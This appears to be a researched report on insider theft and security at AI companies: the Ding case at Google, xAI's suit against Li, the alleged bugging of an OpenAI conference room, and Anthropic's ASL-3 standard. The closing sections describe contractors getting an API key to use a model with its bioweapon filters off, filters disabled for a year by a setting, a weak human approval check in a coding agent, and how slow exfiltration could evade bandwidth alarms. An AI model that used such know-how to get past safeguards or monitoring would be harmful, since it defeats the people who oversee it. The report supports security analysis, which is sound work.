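To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took the secret, intended someone other than its owner to profit from it, and knew or intended that the owner would suffer harm. The intended beneficiary can be anyone else, including the defendant or an American company. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

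To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant took a trade secret intending or knowing that doing so would benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent acting for one. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

Ding's lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law has no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. The jury had to find that when Ding committed the theft, he intended to benefit the Chinese state or knew the theft would do so. It didn't have to find that China had recruited or paid him, or that any official had received a file.

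Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. Chhabria let the new charges proceed, though he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought them if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

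At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers said he had taken personal notes to remember his work, and that being a bad employee is not a crime. They disputed that the documents were valuable. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened the files after uploading them. In their closing argument, his lawyers said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the material (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). The jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

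### Why the judge overturned half the verdict

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months because the best evidence about the Chinese government came from after the alleged theft. The charges dated the theft to between June 2022 and April 2023, but that evidence came from the last four months of 2023, when Ding was seeking state-linked customers and applying to the talent program. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

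Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his personal laptop in December 2023, when his interest in government customers was already clear. But Chhabria thought the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors hadn't presented the December download to the jury as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

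In June the judge upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties and that nothing indicated Ding intended to give trade secrets to officials. By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had formed only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

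Intending to sell to a government is different from intending to help it by stealing, though the difference can be slight in practice. A state-owned company that bought Zhisuan's software might have gained from Google's designs whether or not Ding cared about the state. The court didn't deny that, but found that prosecutors had not proved what Ding intended when he copied the files.

Prosecutors have had mixed results with economic espionage charges in other cases. A judge in the same district acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned chipmaker (*Daily Journal*). The Justice Department dropped its case against the state-owned Pangang Group mid-trial (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). But a jury in New York state convicted Ji Wang, a fiber laser expert who had stolen defense research from his employer and hoped to start a business in China (Justice Department, *Fiber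 Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage and Theft*). Planning to start a private company therefore doesn't rule out a conviction for economic espionage.

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. By October Ding was appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

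On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities under a law against significant theft of American trade secrets (IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)). The law allows sanctions on foreign companies involved in such theft, so the department didn't need the finding about the Chinese government that Chhabria had rejected. Beijing objected strongly to the sanctions.

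### How much did Google lose?

Nobody has shown that Google's designs ended up in a Chinese data center. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defense, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor to support their argument that the technology was extremely valuable and not public.

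The reactions of Chinese companies give some support to Novak. A recruiter relayed one company's comment that Google had designed most of its infrastructure itself, and that people who had worked on it might not adapt well elsewhere. In April 2023, when Ding already had nearly all the files, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down his and his partner's pitch because it lacked technical detail. Someone exploiting 14,000 pages of Google documents should have had plenty of detail to offer. Ding may have been afraid to show what he had, or he may never have used the files.

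Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should worry Google more than reassure it, because a disorganized man who boasted about its technology on a public stage went undetected for 19 months. A more careful employee, with buyers already waiting and no start-up to advertise, would not have prompted the same tip.

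### xAI's accusations against Li

Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li in a California federal court in late August 2025. Li had joined in 2024 as an engineer and helped develop and train xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to xAI's complaint, he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in the summer of 2025 and accepted a job at OpenAI. On July 25 he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, and he resigned three days later.

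xAI says the files described technology better than ChatGPT's, and could save a competitor billions of dollars in research. A company suing over stolen secrets has every reason to value them highly, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the files. If it is accurate, Li's alleged theft went closer to the heart of a frontier AI company than Ding's did, because it concerned the models rather than the data centers.

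xAI, which is suing Li, says it found the copying on August 11 in a review of its security logs, two weeks after he resigned. It says he admitted at a meeting on August 14 that he had taken files and tried to hide it. xAI says it later found material he hadn't mentioned.

In early September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other xAI competitor. Such an order protects the files while the case continues, but does not decide whether the defendant stole anything. The suit is civil, so xAI can win money and court orders, but not a prison sentence.

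Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired Li and other xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and accused Musk of harassment. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file an amended one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

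Her reasoning separates whether an engineer took files from whether the new employer was involved, since an engineer can take files on the way to a new job without the new employer asking for or wanting them. A competitor that accepts such files risks being sued, so it has a reason to keep them out. But it can't easily tell whether a new hire's good idea came from experience or from a copied document.

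### The two cases side by side

| | Ding at Google | Li at xAI, as xAI alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Authorized to read documents on chips and data-center software | Worked on developing and training Grok |
| Method | Over 1,000 files uploaded to a personal cloud account in nearly a year | Files copied to personal storage three days before resigning |
| Detection | An outside tip, followed by a search of old logs | A review of security logs after he resigned |
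| Time from first copying to discovery | About 19 months | About two and a half weeks |
| Destination | His own start-up in China | OpenAI, an American competitor |
| Control that was late | A search of past uploads after the first alert | A check of recent transfers at resignation |

Both men had legitimate access, so stronger passwords or better background checks would probably have made no difference. Narrower access might have helped, since Ding could read detailed specifications of the TPU although his main job was software for GPUs. But The Wire China reports that he also worked on TPUs, and an engineer who makes thousands of chips run together needs to know a good deal about them.

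Limits on where files can go would have been more useful. Google recorded transfers to personal accounts, and xAI's logs apparently recorded the copying to personal storage. Blocking such transfers from work laptops unless a colleague approved them could have interrupted the copying in both cases on the first day. It would have annoyed many honest employees, who often send work to personal accounts for convenience. Google may find such blocking especially hard because its staff use its own cloud storage for work, and the personal version is the same product.

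A cheaper control is to review an employee's recent transfers on the day they resign. At xAI, that would have revealed the alleged copying on July 28 rather than August 11, while the company still had some leverage over him. At Google, a review on December 26 covering the previous two years would have found Ding's uploads before the tip arrived. These reviews would not have stopped the copying, but a company that finds out early can recover devices or ask a court for help before a competitor or foreign buyer has had much time with the files.

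xAI was far quicker than Google. Part of the reason may be that it had many fewer employees to watch, or that Li was leaving and Ding, until the last week, was not. Companies tend to look hardest at people on their way out, which is sensible, but Ding had finished his main series of uploads almost eight months before he resigned.

Neither case proves theft by a foreign state. The court found no adequate evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and the company Li was joining is American. Commercial theft may well be the more common danger, because engineers often move between American AI companies and seldom leave to found a start-up in Beijing. But two cases are weak evidence of how common each kind of theft is, and a professional spy is less likely to appear in court than an engineer who makes mistakes.

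The harm also differs. If xAI's methods reached OpenAI, xAI would lose an advantage over a competitor, but the United States would not lose ground to China. Andreessen and Aschenbrenner were worried about secrets leaving the country. A company's shareholders have reason to fear both kinds of leak, and a restriction on copying files to personal storage works the same way wherever the files are going.

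## The recording device at OpenAI in 2026

Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder in a room where the company's executives met. No court has tried him, and his lawyers are contesting the case. Google had logs of Ding's uploads, even though it took 19 months to search them, but a conversation leaves no such record.

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who has been a legal US resident since September 2020 (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). If he is a permanent resident, US export law would treat him like a citizen. He has degrees from MIT and Berkeley and spent five years at Meta (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). He joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. An ordinary background check would probably have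 given the company no reason to reject him.

### From the first questions to the arrest

About six weeks before the alleged bugging, Alfozan questioned an AI assistant that OpenAI provides for its staff. According to Gioino's detailed account of the FBI's affidavit, Alfozan asked which meeting rooms could hold six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings, and where external partners usually met. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he also asked about building addresses and calendars.

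In September, cameras in OpenAI's offices recorded him near one executive conference room on 10 different days, according to Gioino, or on "a half-dozen occasions", according to ABC News. He had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

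Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to get help building a recorder. Prosecutors attribute those requests to him, partly because the account referred to his own chatbot account and shared technical identifiers with it. They have not charged his wife.

Prosecutors believe he installed the device on or about September 28. Cameras recorded him near the room that day from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. The room had no camera, so there is no footage of anyone installing the device.

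On September 30, an OpenAI team that searches for hidden surveillance equipment found the recorder plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. The company contacted the FBI. It says it used its own AI models to study the device and work out which employee had planted it.

OpenAI then put a camera in the room. At 1:20 p.m. on October 5, the camera recorded Alfozan looking behind the television, but the device was no longer there. The same day he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder, and removed the recorder. He collected the bag from lost and found around noon the next day, then wrote to the company that several items had been stolen, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and a pair of sunglasses. The list Gioino quotes doesn't include a recorder.

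The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day. A court unsealed the complaint on October 13.

Some later reports confuse the two visits. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the October 5 footage shows Alfozan planting the device, but according to the complaint, he had planted it a week earlier. The footage suggests that he knew something had been behind the television, which helps prosecutors, but it doesn't show who put it there.

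### One count of interception

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one violation of the federal Wiretap Act. The maximum sentence is five years, Gioino reports. The offense is "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept spoken conversations. Because an attempt is enough, prosecutors don't have to produce a recording. They apparently had none in October, since OpenAI had copied the device's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files.

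He is not charged with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage. To prove either, prosecutors would have to identify a particular secret and show that he took it, which would have been difficult with an unreadable memory card. ABC News noted that the complaint didn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

Officials described the case more broadly than the charge did. In the US Department of Justice announcement, US Attorney Craig Missakian spoke of prosecuting "those who seek to steal our technology". The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, referred to foreign threats. Readers could easily conclude from these statements that the government had charged Alfozan as a spy.

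OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover conversations or internal documents, and algorithmic insights can leak through both.

The government's allegations grew in November. Prosecutors now say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Investigators also said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations (Focal News, 2026, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*). At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many included discussions that "may contain trade secrets", according to the outlet's summary of the government's motion. Prosecutors say he had AI-generated transcripts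 of some recordings and had sorted them by date and content.

If these allegations are accurate, the device behind the television was only a small part of what happened. It was in place for about two days and OpenAI couldn't read its card, so most of the recordings probably came from other devices or earlier occasions. But Focal News is a small local outlet summarizing one side's motion, and no court has tested the claims. The recordings may contain trade secrets, but this hasn't been proven. The allegations could still lead to further charges.

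### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors allege that in 2025 and 2026 Alfozan was often in touch over WhatsApp with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for a job on a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) attributes these details to a court filing that WIRED covered. Focal News reports that he was also in contact with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

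He had planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and infant son on October 12, on one-way tickets. Prosecutors allege that after his arrest, his wife and son left without him on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

All of this fits an ordinary job offer. Saudi Arabia is investing in AI and has obvious reasons to want an experienced Saudi engineer back, and someone who accepts a job in Riyadh needs a one-way ticket. It also fits the early stages of recruiting a state-directed insider. Saudi Arabia has recruited employees of an American technology company before, at Twitter, so investigators had good reason to examine the contacts. Evidence that Alfozan sent someone in Saudi Arabia a recording or a document, or that someone there asked him for one, would distinguish the two explanations,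 but the messages made public so far concern a job.

Like Alfozan, Ding was preparing to move his career abroad while working for an American company. The judge in Ding's case found that hoping to sell to a government was different from stealing to help it. Prosecutors who wanted to charge Alfozan with economic espionage would have the same problem proving what he intended when he made the recordings.

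### In and out of custody

On October 19 the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan held without bail. He found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in a letter to pay his entire bail. Tse asked whether the offer would stand if he set bail at $10 million, and said it looked like "a blank check", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. If a government had paid, Alfozan would have lost no money by failing to appear.

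Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked for his release again in November. Rizk claimed in the motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected in their response that Rizk seemed to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

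Tse sided with Rizk on November 24 and set a bond of $1 million. He said "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now" and that the government "doesn't have that". Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He is responsible for $500,000 of the bond, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). This addresses much of the judge's earlier objection, because Alfozan and his friends would lose their own money if he fled.

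The judge was deciding whether Alfozan would come back for trial. He didn't rule on whether Alfozan had planted the recorder, and the lack of evidence of spying in November doesn't mean none will emerge later.

Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release. In their November 25 motion, they argued that Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to leave as he had in October, and they described the recordings and transcripts. His lawyer replied that Alfozan had complied fully with the conditions of his release and wasn't a flight risk, according to Focal News. The court scheduled a hearing for December 3.

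### Was October 5 a breakdown in security?

Forlini writes in Fortune that there was "clearly a continued breakdown in security", because Alfozan could enter the conference room again five days after OpenAI had found the recorder. If he did plant the device, his first entry was certainly a security failure. The second entry is harder to judge, because by then the company was working with the FBI.

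OpenAI told Forlini that between September 30 and October 9 it restricted the employee's access to systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It also said it had coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Forlini doesn't give a date for each step. If OpenAI had already barred him from that part of the building by October 5 and he got in anyway, she is right. But the company may not have identified him by then, or investigators may have known who he was and let him return.

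The other events of that week are more consistent with deliberate surveillance than with an oversight. OpenAI had taken the device away and installed a camera with a view of where it had been. Security staff found a second recorder in his bag, then let him collect the bag the next day, apparently without confronting him about it. If OpenAI had only wanted him out of the building, it could have canceled his badge. Still, "clearly" is too strong, because neither OpenAI nor the FBI has said publicly that they set a trap.

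Watching the hiding place would also have been a way to get stronger evidence. Nobody had filmed the device being installed, and standing in a corridor near a room is weak evidence against someone who works in the building. The October 5 footage linked Alfozan to the hiding place.

Letting him come back was still risky. He had a second recorder with him and might have planted it in another room. He might also have destroyed evidence, as Ding did when he deleted files from his laptop before Google locked it. Security staff removed one of those dangers by searching the bag, which they could do only because he had left it unattended.

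OpenAI handled this incident differently from the one in 2023, when it decided not to tell the FBI that a hacker had read its employees' internal discussions. It was also more thorough than Google, whose investigator accepted Ding's signed statement and closed the case without checking his earlier uploads.

### The controls that worked, and the ones that didn't

The sweep worked best, finding a well-hidden device about two days after someone had installed it. Without it, investigators would have had no reason to examine the camera footage. OpenAI says the device was sophisticated and designed to evade detection, but the company has an interest in saying this because it makes the search look better and the lapse look smaller. According to Gioino, the recorder used a thumb-sized circuit board from a commercial manufacturer, and an AI chatbot had helped with the software. The alleged operation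 therefore required an employee's badge but could have been carried out without government funding.

A sweep shows only that a room is clean at the time of the search. If prosecutors are right about the dozens of recordings, a good deal of eavesdropping took place before the team found anything. More frequent sweeps would shorten the time before a hidden device is found, but they take specialists' time, and an employee who carries a recorder in and out between sweeps could still avoid detection.

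The hallway cameras and the staff assistant's records were useful mainly after the discovery. A guard has no reason to stop an engineer who walks past a conference room in his own office, even on 10 days in a month. Questions about room sizes are also ordinary. Asking where executives meet outside guests is more unusual, but an alert for every such question would also flag new employees and anyone arranging a visit. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether anyone had noticed Alfozan's questions before September 30.

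The company could instead have limited what the assistant could reveal. An AI assistant with access to everyone's calendar can tell anyone who asks where and when people are meeting, just as a coding assistant can reproduce restricted code. OpenAI could hide the schedules of executive rooms from people who aren't allowed to reserve them, and apply the same limit to the assistant. This would take little effort. An employee could still sit nearby and watch who goes in, but that takes more time and is more noticeable.

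Access to the room was the most serious weakness. Gioino reports that only executives and their assistants could reserve it, but that rule couldn't physically keep anyone else out, and Alfozan allegedly got in at least twice. A badge reader that admitted only people on a short list would probably have stopped him, and a record of entries on September 28 would have been much better evidence than corridor footage. A camera facing the door, installed before the incident rather than after it, would have served a similar purpose without recording what executives said inside.

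### Barriers around files, and conversations outside them

OpenAI had tightened its security well before this case. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had sped up its existing security effort after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI began keeping much of its proprietary technology on computers with no outside connection, and blocked internet connections that had not been approved. It also restricted some rooms to employees whose fingerprints were on file and increased security at its data centers.

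OpenAI had also introduced a form of compartmentalization, which the newspaper called "information tenting". Employees developing its o1 reasoning model had to check that a colleague was also inside the "tent" before discussing the project in shared parts of the office.

These measures address several of Aschenbrenner's complaints from 2024. They are also consistent with OpenAI's statement that it saw no sign of stolen weights or source code, though that statement doesn't establish whether the barriers prevented a theft or Alfozan never tried to take either.

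Most staff can stay inside their own tents, but a company's leaders have to hear about every project to decide which to fund and which to release. A recorder in an executive conference room could therefore collect secrets from several projects, even if the person who planted it belonged to none of them. That makes such a room one of the most sensitive places in the building, yet OpenAI seems to have protected it less carefully than its computers. If it had been one of the rooms with a fingerprint lock, investigators would presumably have had a list of everyone who went in.

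Network barriers also can't stop an independent recorder that never connects to the network, because the speech it stores doesn't pass through any company system where software could inspect it. The same is true of a phone used to photograph a screen. Blocking unapproved connections should, however, have stopped the alleged uploads to Dropbox if Alfozan made them from a company computer. In that case, either someone had approved the connection or the control failed. The block could not have worked if he used his own device.

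The experts who advised RAND on protecting insights disagreed about whether soundproof rooms and electronic shielding were worth the expense, and this case offers only limited support for them. Soundproofing stops someone from listening through a wall, and shielding can block a hidden device from transmitting, but neither prevents a recorder in the room from saving a conversation for someone to collect later. A lock, an entry log and regular sweeps would address that threat more directly and cost much less.

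None of those measures would stop someone who is allowed in the meeting, such as an executive or an assistant, from recording everything on a phone in their pocket. For the most sensitive discussions, a company could have everyone leave their phones and watches outside, as RAND recommends near model weights at SL4. This would inconvenience a few dozen people, but researchers elsewhere in the building would be unaffected.

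## Anthropic: an exception for insiders, and a warning to shareholders

Anthropic's written ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop theft by criminals, competitors and most of its own employees. It does not cover theft by employees who can access the model weights or by anyone working for a government that has specifically targeted the company.

### The attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic did so as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard makes it harder for users to get that help from the model, and it also protects the model's weights from theft.

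The security half covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It also covers government hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. It doesn't cover the roughly ten private groups with the resources of a state, or government programs that specifically target Anthropic, including by recruiting its staff.

Anthropic reasoned that its tests should confirm that the model would add little to what those groups could already do. A government with its own weapons scientists does not need Claude to make a known weapon. But this reasoning has the same gap as Google DeepMind's case for RAND's level 2, because a dishonest employee could pass the weights to people who do need Claude's help.

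### What makes an insider "sophisticated"

Anthropic divides insiders into two groups. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard covers only basic insiders, and it excludes "state-compromised" insiders whatever access they have.

"Sophisticated" is a misleading word here because the definition depends entirely on access. It covers a careless engineer who keeps the model running but not a gifted hacker in the finance department, who counts as a basic insider. Anthropic therefore promises strong protection against employees who would have to break into the relevant systems, but not against those who can already log in. RAND's SL3 differs from Anthropic's standard on this point, despite the similar name, because it is meant to stop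 a single employee with sensitive access.

Anthropic added the exclusion to its policy on May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated the standard. The timing suggests that the company weakened the standard to one it could meet. It did at least publish the change, which told outsiders more than quietly failing to meet a stricter promise would have.

Anthropic kept the exclusion in 2026 when it made larger changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains these commitments. The third version of the policy dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which the company had found too rigid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new version, still places sophisticated insiders and targeted state attacks out of scope. It says that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

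In 2025, Anthropic gave a different reason, saying that stopping these attackers wasn't necessary at this level of capability. By February 2026, it was also saying that it couldn't yet stop them. On this narrow point, it agrees with Aschenbrenner and Gladstone. The admission doesn't mean the weights would be easy to steal, because several of Anthropic's controls still apply to the people the standard excludes.

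### Two-person approval and the other controls

Anthropic said in 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls. One of them is two-person approval for access to model weights. An employee who needs access confirms their identity with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person then has to authorize the request at the time it is made. Access expires automatically after a limited period.

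By definition, someone who can make such a request is a sophisticated insider. So Anthropic's best-known control against theft by staff applies mainly to people the company doesn't promise to stop under its standard. A lone thief would still have to invent a reason that satisfies a colleague, and the request would leave a record.

This protection depends on how carefully the second person reads each request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar check. It usually asks the user before running a command that the user hasn't approved in advance. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, and thought the likely reason was that users stop paying attention because nearly every command is harmless. Requests for access to the weights are probably rarer and look more serious, but an approver who has seen a hundred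 honest ones may well approve the next without reading it closely.

Many of the other controls work best against outsiders. Hardware keys defeat fake login pages, and a list of permitted software stops most malware from running. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks and makes privileged users log in again every hour. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but an employee at their desk with their own key and company laptop passes all of them.

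Two further controls are more of an obstacle to staff. Anthropic blocks people from writing the weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. It also requires extra review of some changes to the code that handles weights and security, so an engineer can't easily remove a safeguard alone. Claude helps review routine changes.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data its most unusual control. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the company caps the connection at 10 megabits per second, copying the file takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

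| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Weights compressed to half the size | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages, at 100 kilobytes a page | 1.4 gigabytes | 11 seconds | 19 minutes |
| One page of notes on a training method | 3 kilobytes | An instant | An instant |

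The cap gives the security team nine days instead of two hours to notice a theft of weights, though it doesn't prevent the theft. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so copying them would take longer. The extra time helps only if someone reviews the traffic. A patient thief might use only 5% of the permitted speed to avoid attention. One terabyte would then take about 185 days, which is less time than Ding spent copying files from Google. An alarm therefore needs to track the total data leaving over months, as well as react to sudden jumps.

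A low cap is hard to combine with selling access to the model, because the model's answers also have to leave the data center. If the data center produced a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, the text alone would need 32 megabits per second, more than three times the cap in the example. The company would have to send answers through a separate channel and make sure that nobody could hide pieces of the weights in it.

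In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. By February 2026 it was claiming only that the limits made large transfers slower and easier to detect. It also found that, as a side benefit, setting a limit forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

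No practical cap would delay the page of notes, and ASL-3 doesn't cover training methods. Anthropic says only that its wider security program protects intellectual property other than weights.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for their customers, so copies of the weights are stored in those companies' data centers. In late 2025 a critic argued in an online forum that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its ASL-3 commitment to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, because a cloud company could well have such a team. With an executive's backing, the team could alter an access log or redirect a machine, then work on the hardware undisturbed. Anthropic had published a paper on what a data center would need to withstand that kind of attack, and the critic believed that most of those protections were not yet standard.

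The critic objected that Anthropic had promised something it couldn't deliver, but he didn't expect the theft to happen. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and lose many other customers.

Two Anthropic employees answered him. The deputy head of information security wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed the models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions, but he wouldn't discuss particular partners. The second employee wrote that the scenario was out of scope because he counted people with access at a partner company as insiders, and the May 14 change had excluded sophisticated insiders.

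After further questions, the second employee narrowed his answer. He said he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and he didn't know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process" them. He thought the standard did cover cloud staff who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to see the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against these staff, though he said he didn't know every detail of how it had checked its partners.

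The first point in dispute is who counts as a sophisticated insider. If the term includes everyone who can reach the machines, Anthropic kept its promise, but it promised much less protection than readers thought. The critic estimated that this reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people under the exception, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. CISA's definition gives the broad reading some support, because it is based on a person's access and knowledge rather than their employer. But most readers took "insider" to mean Anthropic's staff, and it is an odd word for a cloud company's executives.

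If the term includes only people with authorized access to the weights, Anthropic's compliance depends on whether a technician with physical access could extract the weights from a running machine. One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's server. The security firm NCC Group had examined it and found no gaps that undermined Amazon's claims. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited time on a machine have a long history of getting in. A skilled team could test this by trying to copy a dummy model from one of the actual machines.

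Another participant objected that the exclusion also weakens the promise about criminals, because hackers often start by taking over an employee's account. Hardware keys and approved devices reduce this problem by making accounts hard to take over.

The critic showed that the policy was badly worded, but not that anyone could steal the weights this way. The second employee said he would push for a clearer version, but the February 2026 report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing how many people are in the excluded group, both in its own offices and at its partners.

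### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most serious published failure of access control involved contractors with very little access, supplied by outside companies to rate and test its models. After a tip from outside the company in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models that weren't part of their assigned work. Anthropic disclosed the incident in its August risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it.

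The opening lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it exposed Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the opening the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't get into the company's core networks.

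If these contractors had no access to systems that process weights, they would count as basic insiders, the group that ASL-3 covers. The standard arguably held, because it protects weights and nobody took any, but people with the lowest level of access still reached a model they weren't supposed to use. A competitor with a key like theirs could also collect a model's answers for distillation, without leaving the trail of customer accounts that Moonshot AI allegedly left.

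As in Ding's case at Google, an outsider noticed before the company did. Anthropic acted on the tip in ninety minutes, which is very fast, but without the tip the contractors might have kept using the key for much longer.

The August report also described a longer failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's blocking filters didn't run on any of the contractors' traffic. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

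This second failure involved misuse rather than theft, but it affects how far Anthropic's monitoring can be trusted. In its 2025 report on ASL-3, the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next tasks. That same month, an exception it had overlooked began to hide the work of 50,000 people. Anthropic sensibly concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

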